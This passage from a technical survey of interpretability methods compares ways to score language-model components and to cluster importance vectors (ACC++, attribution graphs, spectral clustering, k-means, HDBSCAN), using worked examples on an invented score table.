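
*R*(*s*, *T*) = Σₜ ‖βₜ‖₁ / ‖γₜ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. On three tasks with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, the method had an average ROC AUC of 97%. This is the chance that a random head from the known circuit ranks above a random head from outside it. It took seconds, compared with hours for ACDC. Because *R* ignores signs, it picks up heads that push against the right answer as readily as those that support it, but it cannot tell them apart.

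O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, score heads without measuring the model's output. They train a sparse autoencoder on head outputs from about ten prompts. Half of the prompts elicit the task, and the other half are similar but have no right answer. For IOI, a third person does the giving in the prompts without a right answer. On each prompt, they reduce a head's output to a code, the index of its most active feature. The head's score is the number of distinct codes that occur only in task prompts, divided by the number of distinct codes in all prompts. If a head has codes 4, 9 and 17 on task prompts and 9 and 30 on the others, two of its four distinct codes occur only in task prompts, so it scores 0.5.

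The procedure usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and recovered known circuits about as well as slower methods, or better. However, each score is for a set of prompts, so it cannot fill one row of an importance table. The codes could fill a row, since each prompt has one code per head, but a code represents a head's output, which later components may not have used.

### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

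ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues used to trace their IOI circuits, asks why each head attends where it does. A head compares the residual stream at the current position, *x*_d, with the stream at each position it could attend to, *x*_s. The comparison score is *x*_dᵀΩ*x*_s, where Ω is a matrix fixed by training. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, breaks this score into a sum over pairs of directions:

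*x*_dᵀΩ*x*_s = Σₖ σₖ (*x*_d · *u*ₖ)(*v*ₖ · *x*_s)

The head matches whatever lies along *u*ₖ at the current position with whatever lies along *v*ₖ at the other one, with strength σₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. ACC++ uses them as follows:

1. Start from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer, and take each strong attention link among them.
2. Split *x*_d into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output into its parts along the *u*ₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the tenth layer there are about 7,500.
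3. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients with 64 steps.
4. Remove the highest-scoring candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.
5. Do the same for the position that the head attends to, with the *v*ₖ. Then repeat the procedure for every head that sent a signal, until there are no strong attention links left to explain.

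Step 3 has to account for competition between positions, because attention weights always add up to 1. If *C*ᵢⱼ is what candidate *i* adds to the comparison score of position *j*, its importance for attention to position *s* is

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ *p*ₛ(*t*) [*C*ᵢₛ − Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*)] d*t*

where *p*(*t*) are the attention weights after multiplying all comparison scores by *t*. A candidate that adds the same amount to every position makes the bracket zero. This is correct, because it does not affect where the head attends.

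The threshold is *k*/*d*, where *d* is the number of positions the token can attend to and *k* is 2.5 for IOI. At the fifteenth token, ACC++ therefore explains attention weights above 0.167, which is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly. Franco and colleagues chose *k* from the distribution of attention weights and have no general rule for setting it.

ACC++ gets all the activations from one forward pass, and the rest is matrix arithmetic. It produces a list of edges, each present or absent. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for the previous version of the method. ACC++ selects edges by their effect on attention rather than on the model's answer, but ablating the selected signals reduced IOI performance much more than ablating random ones. It does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so the circuit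 may omit parts of the mechanism upstream of an MLP block.

Attribution graphs have roughly the opposite strengths. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses sparse features to approximate the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they add error terms that exactly make up the difference from the original MLP outputs, and freeze the attention weights at their original values. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from its sources, and the edge from a source to a target is the source's activation times the weight between them. If two features with activations of 2 and 0.5 connect to a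 third with weights of 0.6 and −0.8, and an error term adds 0.3, the third receives 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1.

To get one score per feature, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges, scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1, and add up all paths to the output. With the scaled edges in a matrix *A*, the total is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

If the output gets 75% of its input from feature F and 25% from feature G, and F gets 40% of its input from G, then G's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55. Influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablations.

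The graph cannot explain the attention weights because they are frozen. When the model predicts the second "Hill" by induction, the graph shows that the prediction came from the first "Hill", but not why the model attended to it. The dictionary can also divide one mechanism into many features, so two inputs that use the same mechanism can have importance vectors with little overlap. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Several narrower features covered the prompts instead, and the features became narrower still in larger transcoders.

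### Backup components and cancelling effects

Scores from ablating one component at a time are unreliable when components depend on each other. Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing unless the name mover is ablated, when it adds 2.5. Ablating the name mover alone lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and ablating the backup alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers it by 3. The individual scores add up to a sixth of the joint effect. The gradient estimate for the name mover may be closer to 3 if a slight change in its output does not trigger the backup. It would then be a worse estimate of the ablation's effect but a better description of what the head does in normal operation.

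Cancelling effects cause the opposite error. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, each has a large score, although removing both changes nothing. The scores are still informative if each head has its own column, but if the whole layer is scored as one component, the two effects cancel in the layer's score. Effects can also cancel between positions. For ordinary text, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all token positions, so a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another may score near zero.

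Wu and Barez blame such interactions, together with noise in the gradients, for the poor quality of circuits from single prompts. They used EAP-IG to pick 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance when they averaged the scores over the IOI dataset, but less than 50% on average when they used each prompt's own scores. Averaging helps because it dilutes the high scores that some connections get on only a few prompts. But clustering may need those connections to distinguish one group of inputs from another.

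Single-prompt scores did even worse on astronomy questions from a multiple-choice test. The method needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to beat a random selection, and more integration steps did not help. Wu and Barez scored several paraphrases of a question, built a circuit from each paraphrase, and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. On average, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of that behaviour. Small circuits therefore existed, but the single-prompt scores evidently failed to identify them.

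### Cost and stability

The number of passes often decides which score is feasible. These are approximate figures for GPT-2 small with 10,000 inputs:

| Score | Passes per input | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each of 156 heads and MLP blocks | 157 | 1.6 million |
| Ablating each of 32,491 connections, two runs each | 64,982 | 650 million |
| Gradient approximation | 3 | 30,000 |
| EAP-IG with 10 steps | about 20 | 200,000 |
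| ACC++ | 1, plus matrix arithmetic | 10,000 |

Attribution graphs also take little compute per prompt, but they require first training a transcoder, which had up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

EAP scores take less compute than exact scores but vary more across inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small and compared them with EAP. They report each connection's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across inputs divided by the absolute value of its mean. This was often around 0.5 for exact scores and above 1 for EAP.

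Méloux and colleagues treat both figures as signs of instability because they want one circuit for the whole task. For clustering, the two figures mean different things. Exact ablation always gives the same result for a given input and replacement, so its variation across inputs reflects real differences, either in how the model processes the inputs or in the replacements. Clustering relies on this variation. EAP's approximation adds further variation, which a clustering algorithm cannot separate from the real differences. One safeguard is to run exact ablations for a few hundred pairs of inputs and components and check how well the EAP estimates match them.

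The circuits built from averaged scores were unstable too. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and extracted a circuit from each with EAP-IG. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number found in either circuit. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the task of completing a span of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only 3 in common. Yet these circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of the inputs. Researchers who cluster importance vectors should therefore repeat the analysis with a second replacement value or a second estimator, because clusters that depend on one setting may be artefacts of it.

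The choice of score depends on what the researcher needs to know:

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a few components accurately | Ablation, with a matched input if possible | One run per component; misses backups |
| Compare components across a whole task | Optimal ablation | A fitted constant for each component |
| Remove redundant features from a small circuit | Cluster resampling | Slow; tried on a tiny model |
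| Score all components on thousands of texts | Gradient approximation | Too low for saturated components |
| Do the same where saturation is likely | Integrated gradients | More passes; depends on the path |
| Group predictions without choosing components | Parameter gradients | Hard to assign to components |
| Find heads for or against an answer quickly | Contextual decomposition | No sign; depends on splitting rules |
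| Find the heads behind a known task | Discrete autoencoder codes | Needs contrasting prompts; one score per set |
| Explain where heads attend on one prompt | ACC++ | Does not trace through MLP blocks |
| Explain which features led to an output | Attribution graphs | Attention unexplained; needs a transcoder |
| Describe what the model represents | Raw activations | Active parts may have no effect |

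## Turning scores into clusters

A clustering algorithm needs a rule for how similar two importance vectors are, and most choices in preparing the scores change that rule. The scores below are invented. A positive score means the component helps the prediction.

| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Head C | Early MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| P2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
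| P4 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| P5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| P6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

P1 and P2 depend on head A, P3 and P4 on head B, and P5 and P6 on head C, so a good method should return three pairs. The early MLP makes this difficult because it has the highest score on every prompt.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

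Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. P1 and P2 have a cosine similarity of 0.996. P1 and P3 use different heads but still have a similarity of 0.73, because the MLP contributes 8.70 of the 9.09 in their dot product, P1 · P3.

### Signs and scale

The sign of a score shows whether a component helps or hurts. For example, a prompt with the scores (−2.0, 0.1, 0.0, 3.0), on which head A pushes against the right answer, has a cosine similarity to P1 of 0.39 with signs and 1 without them. Marks and colleagues keep the signs, while Rai and colleagues rank connections by the absolute value of their scores.

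The signs of the scores are useful for finding mechanisms that cause errors, but they can also separate inputs that the model processes in the same way. A head that copies the most recent name helps if that name comes next and hurts if another one does, even though it does the same thing in both cases. This matters less in samples that contain only correct predictions.

Differences in vector length are often unhelpful, since length can depend on the model's confidence. Dividing every score of P1 by five doesn't change the vector's direction, but the straight-line distance between the original and scaled vectors is 2.89, more than the 2.62 between P1 and P3. Cosine similarity ignores length. For methods that use straight-line distances, researchers can first divide each vector by its length. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(*x*, *y*), so pairs with higher cosine similarity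 are closer together.

### Subtracting column means

A researcher can reduce the influence of the MLP by subtracting each column's mean. The means here are 0.70, 0.73, 0.42 and 3.00, and subtracting them turns P1 into (1.30, −0.63, −0.42, 0.00) and P3 into (−0.60, 1.17, −0.42, −0.10). The cosine similarity is now 0.99 between P1 and P2, and −0.65 between P1 and P3.

Subtracting the means moves all the points by the same amount, so it changes angles but not straight-line distances. It has to come after any correction for length. If the means are subtracted first, P1 and the copy with scores one fifth as large have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, mostly because the copy's MLP score is then far below average.

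Subtracting the mean can cause problems if one mechanism dominates the sample. With 98 copies of P1 and two of P3, the mean for head A is 1.96, so P1's score for that head falls from 2.0 to 0.04. The majority's vectors then lie close to zero, where small errors in the scores determine their angles. Subtracting the mean also removes whatever all the inputs share, which in a sample from a single task includes the common part of the mechanism. This is fine for finding differences, but describing the whole circuit requires the original scores.

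Some researchers also divide each column by its standard deviation, which gives all components equal weight. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Spectroscopy* with scores called susceptibilities. They randomly perturb a model's parameters near their trained values and measure how strongly a quantity tied to each attention head covaries with the loss on one token. They then subtract each row's mean, because a pattern common to all tokens would otherwise dominate the distances.

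Standardising is risky for a component that barely varies. The MLP's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.13, so dividing by it makes its small fluctuations count as much as the difference between using head A and not using it. Standardising lowers the similarity of P1 and P2 from 0.99 to 0.71.

### Thresholds and sets

A researcher can also discard the sizes of the scores and record only which components matter. With a threshold of 0.5, P1 and P2 become the set {A, MLP}, P3 and P4 become {B, MLP}, and P5 and P6 become {C, MLP}. The Jaccard distance compares two sets:

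*d*(*S*, *T*) = 1 − |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|

It is 0 for P1 and P2. P1 and P3 share one of three components, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The table compares the measures so far:

| Measure | P1 and P2 | P1 and P3 | P1 and P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw scores | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cosine, column means subtracted | 0.99 | −0.65 | −0.33 |
| Cosine, columns standardised | 0.71 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
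| Jaccard distance, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Thresholds prevent many small scores from adding up to a large difference, but they exaggerate small differences near the cutoff. With a threshold of 1.1, P5 would keep only the MLP and P6 would keep both the MLP and head C, so the distance between them would be 0.5.

Rai and colleagues keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total size of an input's scores, instead of using a fixed threshold. This adjusts for inputs with generally higher or lower scores. On the invented table, 99% is too high. The MLP and head A make up 98.0% of P1's total, so the rule also adds head B, with its score of 0.1. For P3, it adds head A. Both prompts end up with the set {A, B, MLP}, so the distance between them is 0. A 90% rule would recover the three pairs. Having only four columns exaggerates the problem, but the percentage needs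 checking on real data too.

Jaccard distances also depend on circuit size. If one circuit has 100 connections and another has the same 100 plus 100 more, their distance is 0.5, even if the second circuit is larger only because of a looser cutoff.

### Spectral clustering

Michaud and colleagues and Marks and colleagues use spectral clustering, which treats the inputs as a network in which similar inputs have strong links. It works as follows:

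1. Compute the cosine similarity *C*ᵢⱼ of every pair of inputs.
2. Convert it to an angular similarity, *S*ᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(*C*ᵢⱼ)/π. This is 1 for the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 0 for opposite ones.
3. Add up each row of *S*, put the sums on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, and compute the *k* leading eigenvectors of *D*^(−1/2) *S* *D*^(−1/2), where *k* is the number of clusters.
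4. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so every input now has *k* coordinates. Group the inputs by these coordinates with k-means, which the next part describes.

Step 3 gives similar coordinates to inputs that are strongly linked to the same neighbours. Subtracting the column means from the invented table gives angular similarities between 0.91 and 0.95 within the three pairs and between 0.24 and 0.40 across them. With the raw scores, the similarity is 0.97 between P1 and P2 and 0.76 between P1 and P3. Michaud and colleagues scale each gradient to length 1 but do not subtract column means, so anything common to all gradients raises every similarity.

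Spectral clustering can find groups with irregular shapes, because a chain of neighbours can link two inputs in the same cluster. It relies on links within clusters being much stronger than links between them, and it puts every input in a cluster. The main computational burden is the matrix *S*, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 inputs. Using parameter gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did, adds to this burden, since 10,000 gradients with 19 million entries each take up about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They computed the similarities in a few hours on one GPU.

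### k-means and random projections

The k-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the within-cluster sum of squares

*W*ₖ = Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − centre of *x*ᵢ's cluster‖²

k-means never compares inputs with each other, so its cost per round grows with the number of inputs times the number of clusters times the length of the vectors. It works best if the clusters are compact, roughly round and similar in spread. It can also stop at a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

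For their largest sample, Marks and colleagues used k-means on 100,000 gradients, which they first shortened to 30,000 numbers each with a sparse random projection. Each new number is a sum of randomly chosen gradient entries with random signs:

*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *R*ⱼᵢ *g*ᵢ

*R*ⱼᵢ is nonzero with probability 32/30,000, and is then 1 or −1 with equal probability. Because the signs are random, the products of different entries in *y*ⱼ² cancel on average, so the expected value of *y*ⱼ² is (32/30,000)‖*g*‖². The expected sum of all 30,000 squares is therefore 32‖*g*‖². The same holds for the difference between two gradients, so the projection preserves relative distances on average. The squared distance is typically off by about 1% if the difference is spread over very many parameters. If the difference lies in a single parameter, the error is typically about 18%, because the number of sums that include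 this parameter varies around 32 with a standard deviation of 5.7.

The shortened gradients contain 3 billion numbers instead of about 1.9 trillion. But each number mixes about 20,000 parameters, so a researcher cannot tell from the cluster centres which components matter. To find out, the researcher has to go back to the inputs and score the components separately.

Rai and colleagues mark each connection as present or absent, which gives each input a vector of between about 10,000 and 1 million entries, depending on the model. They reduce these vectors to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and then run k-means. PCA subtracts each connection's mean, so a connection that is present on every input drops out. But PCA may also lose rare mechanisms. A connection present on 0.5% of inputs has a variance of about 0.005,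 compared with 0.25 for one present on half of them, so a rare mechanism will have little influence on the 20 dimensions unless it involves many connections that occur together.

### Hierarchical clustering

Franco and colleagues compute the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and use average-linkage hierarchical clustering. Each input starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members:

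*d*(*G*, *H*) = (1 / |*G*||*H*|) Σ *d*(*x*, *y*), over all *x* in *G* and *y* in *H*

Hierarchical clustering records the distance at which each merge happens, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the clusters. On the invented sets, the three pairs merge at 0 and all the other merges happen at 0.67, so any cut between these heights gives the correct clusters.

The tree shows broad and narrow groups together, and nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. But the algorithm cannot undo an early merger. It also compares clusters by their average distance, which may be a poor summary of a large cluster with two distinct parts. The 3,000 prompts in this experiment make about 4.5 million pairs, which is manageable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs.

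### Density-based clustering

The algorithms described so far assign every input to a cluster. Density-based algorithms form clusters from regions with many inputs, separated by regions with few, and may leave some inputs unassigned. The simplest version uses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An input with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other go in the same cluster, and their neighbours join it. The remaining inputs are left unassigned as noise.

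Suppose a seventh prompt, P7, uses heads A and B equally, with scores (1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 3.0). The prompts in each of the three pairs are less than 0.4 apart, while P7 is at least 1.15 from every other prompt. A density-based algorithm with a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of one neighbour finds the three pairs and leaves P7 out. K-means with three clusters puts P7 with P1 and P2, because their centre is 1.24 away, closer than the centre of P3 and P4 at 1.38.

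Leaving such inputs out is more accurate than forcing them into a group. But the unassigned inputs can include both inputs that combine mechanisms and inputs that use a rare mechanism, with too few examples to form a dense region. The method also works less well on long vectors, because distances between points tend to be similar when there are many dimensions.

HDBSCAN, a popular version, considers all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the attention patterns of models that write code. These patterns show where each head attends but not whether this matters for the output. The smallest model produced 79.2 million patterns and the largest 211.2 million, too many to compare across the full dataset. The researchers therefore took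 each head's roughly 110,000 patterns separately, reduced them to eight dimensions with a method called UMAP, and clustered them. Each prediction then has one cluster label per head, or 720 labels in the smallest model, and grouping the predictions would take another round of clustering. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort densities, so some of the gaps HDBSCAN finds may come from UMAP.

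Gordon and colleagues use a related method for 780,000 tokens. They link each token to its nearest neighbours and look for groups with low conductance:

conductance = (total weight of links leaving the group) / (total weight of all links of its members)

The denominator counts links inside the group twice, once for each end. If each prompt in the invented table has a link only to its nearest neighbour, the group {P1, P2} has a conductance of 0 and {P1, P3} has a conductance of 1. The algorithm starts from one token and ranks the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start visits them. It cuts the ranking where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance. It rejects groups whose conductance is too high, removes the tokens it has examined, and starts again from another token. Most early attempts land in a large, dense region without clear boundaries, which the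 algorithm rejects piece by piece. It then finds smaller groups around the edge.

| Algorithm | Assumption about clusters | Main cost | Can leave inputs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Strong links inside, weak links between | Similarity of every pair | No |
| k-means | Compact, round, similar spread | Inputs × clusters × vector length, per round | No |
| Average linkage | Small average distance inside | Distance of every pair | No |
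| Density-based | Dense regions with sparse gaps | Neighbours of every input | Yes |
| Conductance | Few links leave the group | Nearest neighbours of every input | Yes |

### Choosing the number of clusters

Adding clusters always lets *W*ₖ fall, so a researcher cannot choose the number of clusters by minimising it. For the six prompts, the lowest values for one to six clusters are 10.76, 4.38, 0.17, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The elbow method picks three clusters because the improvement nearly stops there, though real data rarely have such a clear elbow.

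The silhouette score compares *a*, an input's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with *b*, its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

P1 has *a* = 0.32 and *b* = 2.16, which gives a silhouette score of 0.85. Researchers choose the number of clusters that gives the highest average score. *ADAG*, which groups features instead of inputs, compares clustering methods by silhouette score, by how evenly sized the groups are, and by how often contributions within a group have opposing signs.

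The gap statistic compares *W*ₖ with its value on artificial data that have no clusters:

Gap(*k*) = average of ln *W*ₖ on the artificial data − ln *W*ₖ

The usual rule is to choose the smallest number of clusters, *k*, after which adding another brings no clear improvement. Rai and colleagues used this rule for mixtures of different tasks, but found that it split mixtures of variants of one task into too many clusters. For those, they set *k* to the number of variants. This is reasonable for testing whether the algorithm can recover known groups, but in ordinary text the number of groups would be unknown.

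Marks and colleagues chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one context. This rule works on the invented table, where dividing the prompts into three clusters gives three with more than one prompt, while dividing them into two or four gives only two. But the rule favours small clusters over ones that contain all of a mechanism's prompts. If each mechanism had four prompts instead of two, splitting each cluster into pairs would give six clusters with more than one prompt instead of three.

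Michaud and colleagues show examples from a run with 400 clusters and say that the right number is unclear in advance. They also simulated gradients for 1,000 subtasks of very different sizes and ran spectral clustering with 100, 200 or 500 clusters, so it had to merge many subtasks. The number of clusters affected how quickly cluster sizes fell from largest to smallest. Even when they combined the curves for several numbers of clusters, their estimate of the exponent that determines the subtask sizes had an error of around 0.2.

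Clustering algorithms that do not take the number of clusters as an input still have settings that determine it, such as the cutting height, the radius or the highest acceptable conductance. The number can also depend on the quality of the scores. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in a model with 14 million parameters but only 241 to 358 in larger ones. The larger models probably do not have fewer mechanisms. They suggest that the lower counts may come from noisier distances, harder sampling, or responses to more patterns at once.

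None of these criteria can show that the clusters are real, even in the weak sense that the data contain separate groups. Suppose a model combines heads A and B in every proportion, so that the inputs lie evenly along a line from "only A" to "only B", without a gap. If k-means cuts this line in half, the average silhouette score is still 0.63, which looks like good separation. The gap statistic has a similar weakness, because importance vectors can differ from its artificial data in many ways without forming clusters.

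Clear gaps between clusters would not show that the clusters reflect different mechanisms either, because the criteria measure only how the vectors are arranged. Prompts that end in the same token or come from the same template can form tight, well-separated groups for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Repeating the clustering on random halves of the sample would reveal groups that depend on a few inputs, but it would not rule out grouping by output token.

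### How much detail to record

A circuit can be recorded at three levels of detail, which Franco and colleagues compare. For GPT-2 small, they are:

| Level | Possible entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 156 | Head A is in the circuit |
| Connections | 10,296 | The early MLP sends a signal to head A |
| Connections with directions | 658,944 | It does so along direction 12 |

There are 66 pairs of layers × 13 components in the earlier layer × 12 heads in the later one = 10,296 connections. Each head can read 64 directions, which makes 658,944 possible columns, but Franco and colleagues keep only those that occur in at least one circuit.

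Suppose the early MLP sends head A a signal along direction 12 on P1 and along direction 40 on P2. The two circuits have the same components and connections, so their Jaccard distance is 0 at either level. If each entry also includes the direction, the circuits share no entries and the distance is 1. Recording only components or connections can therefore miss differences in the information a head receives. In the IOI experiments, finer detail separated the prompts better.

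But more detail also makes the result more sensitive to noise. If two directions carry nearly the same signal and a small error determines which one the tracing method selects, two equivalent circuits will look unrelated. Comparing clusters at all three levels helps locate a difference. If two groups separate only when the directions are included, they probably use the same components with different signals, or the tracing method selected inconsistently between similar directions.

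### Picking a typical circuit

Once the clusters exist, a researcher needs one circuit to study for each. Franco and colleagues pick the member with the smallest total distance to the others:

*ĉ* = the circuit *c* in the cluster that minimises Σᵢ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*)

For a cluster with the circuits {A, MLP}, {A, B, MLP} and {A, C, MLP}, the total distances are 0.67, 0.83 and 0.83, so the representative is {A, MLP}. A circuit outside the cluster could have a smaller total, but never less than half the representative's. To see why, suppose *c*\* is the circuit with the smallest possible total. The distance between two members is at most the sum of their distances to *c*\*, so the members' average total is at most twice the total for *c*\*. The representative's total is no larger than that average.

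The alternative is to average the scores in each cluster and extract a circuit from the averages, as Rai and colleagues do by running an ordinary circuit discovery method on each group. Averaging reduces noise. A representative may include peculiarities of its prompt, but it is a circuit that the tracing method found on an actual input. If a cluster contains two mechanisms by mistake, the average will mix them, and the representative will probably show only the more common one.

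### Inputs that use several mechanisms

Polygenic predictions, which depend on several mechanisms, do not fit any scheme that gives each input one label. Matrix factorisation describes each input as a weighted combination instead:

*X* ≈ *WH*

*X* is the table of scores. Each row of *H* is the score pattern of one mechanism, and each row of *W* shows how much one input uses each mechanism. k-means is the special case where every row of *W* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

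For the invented table, the rows of *H* could be the averages of the three pairs. Half of the pattern for head A plus half of the pattern for head B is

0.5 × (1.90, 0.15, 0.05, 3.10) + 0.5 × (0.05, 2.00, 0.10, 3.00) ≈ (0.98, 1.08, 0.08, 3.05)

This is close to P7's scores of (1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 3.0), so factorisation can give P7 the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of forcing it into one pair or discarding it.

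However, more than one decomposition fits the table. The MLP could be part of all three patterns, as here, or form a fourth pattern that every prompt uses, so we can't tell from the fit whether it belongs to each mechanism or is a separate one. Requiring all entries to be positive or most weights to be zero narrows the options. But the positive requirement rules out negative scores, unless helpful and harmful effects go in separate columns. The researcher also has to choose the number of patterns. And the decomposition is valid only if scores add up, which they don't if one component takes over when another is missing.

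No published work seems to have applied this kind of factorisation, with positive or sparse weights, to the importance vectors of a language model's inputs. The closest is *Structural Inference* (2025), which applies PCA to the susceptibilities of individual tokens. According to Gordon and colleagues, its main result was that, in an attention-only model with 3 million parameters, the components link induction patterns in the text to the heads that carry out induction. PCA is also a factorisation, but it allows negative weights and requires perpendicular directions, so a component often describes a contrast between mechanisms. On the invented table, the first component is roughly head A minus head B. It is positive for P1 and P2, negative for P3 and P4, and close to zero for P5 and P6.

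Gordon and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect mixtures. They show that a token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum over patterns in the training text:

χ(*x*, *y*) = Σ *s*(*x*, *y*) χ_pattern − constant

Here *s*(*x*, *y*) measures how much a pattern explains why token *y* follows context *x*, and χ_pattern is the model's response to that pattern. A cluster forms if many tokens share a strong pattern that the model responds to. The weights *s* depend only on the text, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons will have similar vectors in any model. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model does not respond to will have the same vector. Nobody can compute the weights directly, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation. Gordon and colleagues assign each token to at most one cluster. They suggest that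 larger models may need dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to allow several patterns per token.

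## Clusters found in ordinary text

Clustering inputs is most useful if it can find mechanisms that nobody was looking for, which requires running it on ordinary text with no task in mind. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023, and Marks and colleagues did it in 2024. Both used the smallest Pythia language model available at the time, which has 70 million parameters, or 19 million without the embeddings. Because they used the same model, the second study doesn't show that the first one's results hold for other models.

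### Clustering by gradient

Michaud and colleagues called their method quanta discovery from gradients because they hoped each cluster would show one quantum, the unit of skill in their theory. They used spectral clustering on the gradients for 10,000 confidently predicted tokens to divide the tokens into 400 clusters.

The gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar, and those for irrelevant parameters should be close to zero. If it uses different modules, the two gradients should hardly overlap. Michaud and colleagues therefore treated similar gradients as a sign of a shared mechanism, though they called the approach crude.

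The mathematics shows what this similarity measures. As explained earlier, the gradient for a single weight is *g*ᵢ*u*ⱼ, where *u* is the input to the weight matrix and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product of the gradients for two samples is therefore

Σᵢⱼ (*g*ᵢ*u*ⱼ)(*g*′ᵢ*u*′ⱼ) = (*g* · *g*′)(*u* · *u*′)

So two samples count as similar only if the matrix receives similar inputs on both and the same change to its output would help both. If the inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the output gradients 0.9, the product is 0.72. If the output gradients have a similarity of only 0.1, the product is 0.08. Comparing activations would measure only the similarity of the inputs.

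However, the second factor favours samples that end in the same token. Near the end of the model, a helpful change raises the logit of the correct token and lowers those of its rivals, so two samples with the same correct token have partly similar output gradients even if the rivals differ. If the directions for all these tokens are perpendicular and equally long, the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0 if the correct tokens differ too. Two unrelated mechanisms that produce the same token will therefore look somewhat alike in the last layers. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the embedding and unembedding matrices, partly because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation, but the effect remains in the other parameters of the last layers.

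Many of the 400 clusters showed a coherent behaviour. In most of them, the samples had the same next token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these clusters by hand and concluded that the model usually predicted the token for a coherent reason. A few clusters were more abstract. In one, the model continued number sequences, and the next token could be any of several numbers. A shared next token cannot explain this cluster, but the texts do resemble each other because each contains a number sequence.

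The same method gave similar results on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on children's stories, with a looser cutoff that included any token to which the model gave a probability above one half. One cluster contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later" and "All of a sudden". Another contained the quotation marks that open a character's speech, and a third contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story. The comma cluster is much narrower than the set of all samples that end in a comma, which is evidence that the method does not group samples by output alone. But a simple text search for time phrases at the start of a sentence would have found the same samples. Michaud and colleagues report no comparison with clusters based on wording, and they do not say how many clusters were coherent. They present the clusters as examples of skills for others to study, not as explanations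 of how the model works.

### Cluster sizes and the scaling law

The theory of quanta also makes a prediction about the sizes of the clusters, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is coherent. The theory assumes, as mentioned earlier, that the model needs the *k*-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1). Two further steps connect this to the loss:

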